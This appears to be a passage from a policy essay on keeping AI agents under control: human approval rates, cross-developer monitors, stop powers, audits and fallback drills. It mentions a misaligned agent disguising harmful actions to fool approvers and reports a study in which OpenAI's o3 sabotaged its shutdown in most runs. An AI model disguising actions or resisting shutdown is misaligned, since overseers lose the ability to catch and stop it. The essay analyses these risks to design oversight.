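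*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. A human in the loop therefore adds the least accuracy in the situation Christiano describes, where AI systems know their domains better than people do. These experiments measured average performance, though, and a human approver who makes results slightly worse overall might still prevent a rare disaster.

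Human approval adds little if the approver doesn't understand the work, because it helps only when the approver rejects harmful actions at a higher rate than good ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An approver who can't tell the difference and rejects 5% at random will stop, on average, half a harmful action and about 50 good ones. Of the actions that go ahead, 1% are still harmful. An approver who understands the work might reject 8 of the 10 harmful actions and the same 5% of good ones, which would reduce the harmful share to about 0.2%.

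One approver working an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds to review each of the 1,000 actions. A misaligned agent could also choose harmful actions that look just like good ones, in which case a skilled approver would do no better than one who rejects actions at random.

People have sometimes overruled a machine at a critical moment. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and ground radar showed nothing. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the Patriot system classified it as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and poor communications with other units. Unlike Petrov, they had very little evidence that did not come from the system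 they were checking.

An organisation can measure how well the people who approve an AI agent's proposals catch harmful ones. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records how many the screeners catch. A company could similarly add harmful proposals to an agent's output and record how many its approvers reject. The test would cost little, but it would cover only the kinds of harm that somebody had thought to include.

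Human approval is best reserved for a small number of decisions, with enough time and independent evidence for reviewers to judge each one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for actions that have serious effects or are hard to reverse. They also say that people, not the AI agent, should decide which actions need approval.

### Using models from different developers

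A company can use one developer's model to do the work and another developer's model to check it. This is meant to weaken the third premise, because a misaligned system would then have to deceive or win over a monitor with different training. The same agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems. The main limitation is that models from different companies still share many errors.

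Engineers met a similar problem with ordinary software. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Airbus nevertheless uses two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and with software from separate teams, which suggests that its engineers consider even imperfect independence worth paying for.

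Dividing the work itself among several models also makes it easier to switch one off. If five models each plan a fifth of a company's deliveries, staff can switch one off and divide its share among the other four, which each take on a quarter more work. If one model plans all the deliveries, switching it off stops them all. Using several models requires extra contracts and testing, and the company probably has to give some work to a model that isn't the best available. The arrangement won't help if all five models have to be switched off at once.

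### The power to stop a system

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

A month earlier, Microsoft had published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

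The code depends on the model's cooperation, so it protects people only if training succeeds. Nadella's proposal could also protect them from an uncooperative model, if the model can't interfere with the means of stopping it. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and warned that its computer would shut down before it finished them. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged it in only 7. The instruction helped, but a company would be safer if staff could cut off the model's access to the computers and accounts it uses.

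Stopping a system also takes time, as OpenAI's slow response to a flagged agent showed, and doesn't undo what the system has already done. In Australia, an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

Above all, the person with the authority to stop an AI system must be willing to do so. Someone who can stop the system that runs a city's electricity supply will hesitate if that would cause a blackout. The power to stop a system counters the fourth premise only if a fallback is ready to take over.

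### What outside auditors could learn

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House on deadlines for safety measures they had promised in September. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines in January cover control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and Faisal reports no penalty for missing a deadline.

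With enough access, an auditor could test a company's models, read its records of incidents and time how long staff take to stop an agent. These checks would show whether the company can control its own systems. They would reveal much less about dependence on those systems, because that develops among the company's customers.

An auditor who finds that a port operator sends a model a million requests a day can't tell from that number whether the port is using it to translate emails or to decide which ship docks first. Even if the auditor found out, only a drill at the port would show whether the staff could manage without the model. An auditor at one company also can't see whether the port's suppliers and the local hospital rely on the same model through other firms. If customers run a freely available model on their own computers, its developer may have no record of their use.

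Governments could instead get this information from users, by requiring operators of essential services to report which AI systems they rely on, what would stop without them, and how the last drill went. Banks and insurers in the EU already have to keep a register of their technology suppliers for regulators. A similar register for ports, hospitals and power companies would show how many of them depend on the same few models. However, it would take work to keep up to date and would be a target for spies.

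### The case against restrictions

People can die because AI is kept out of essential work. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo carried out the study itself, but a benefit anywhere near that size would be a strong argument against making people supervise every journey.

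In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI helped radiologists read the X-rays and decided which ones needed a second reader. Radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings than with standard screening. Requiring two people to read every X-ray would have undone much of that reduction in work.

Restraint can also fail because rivals don't share it, as in the example of the two delivery companies. If only careful developers and governments hold back, the least careful ones could end up with the most powerful systems. Laws that bind every competitor avoid part of this problem, but they can be delayed, as the EU's postponement shows.

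These objections are stronger against some measures than others. A self-driving taxi that fails can hurt someone, but people can still take the other taxis off the road, so the taxis' safety record is a poor argument for letting AI run the police or the power grid. Requiring a person to approve every action is much harder to defend, because it gives up most of AI's speed and often catches few mistakes.

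The objections are weakest against fallback drills. A port that practises working without AI for two days a year can use AI on the other 363. It benefits even if its rivals don't do the same, because it will also cope better with a cyberattack or an ordinary breakdown. But a company can save money by skipping the drills, so governments would probably have to require them.
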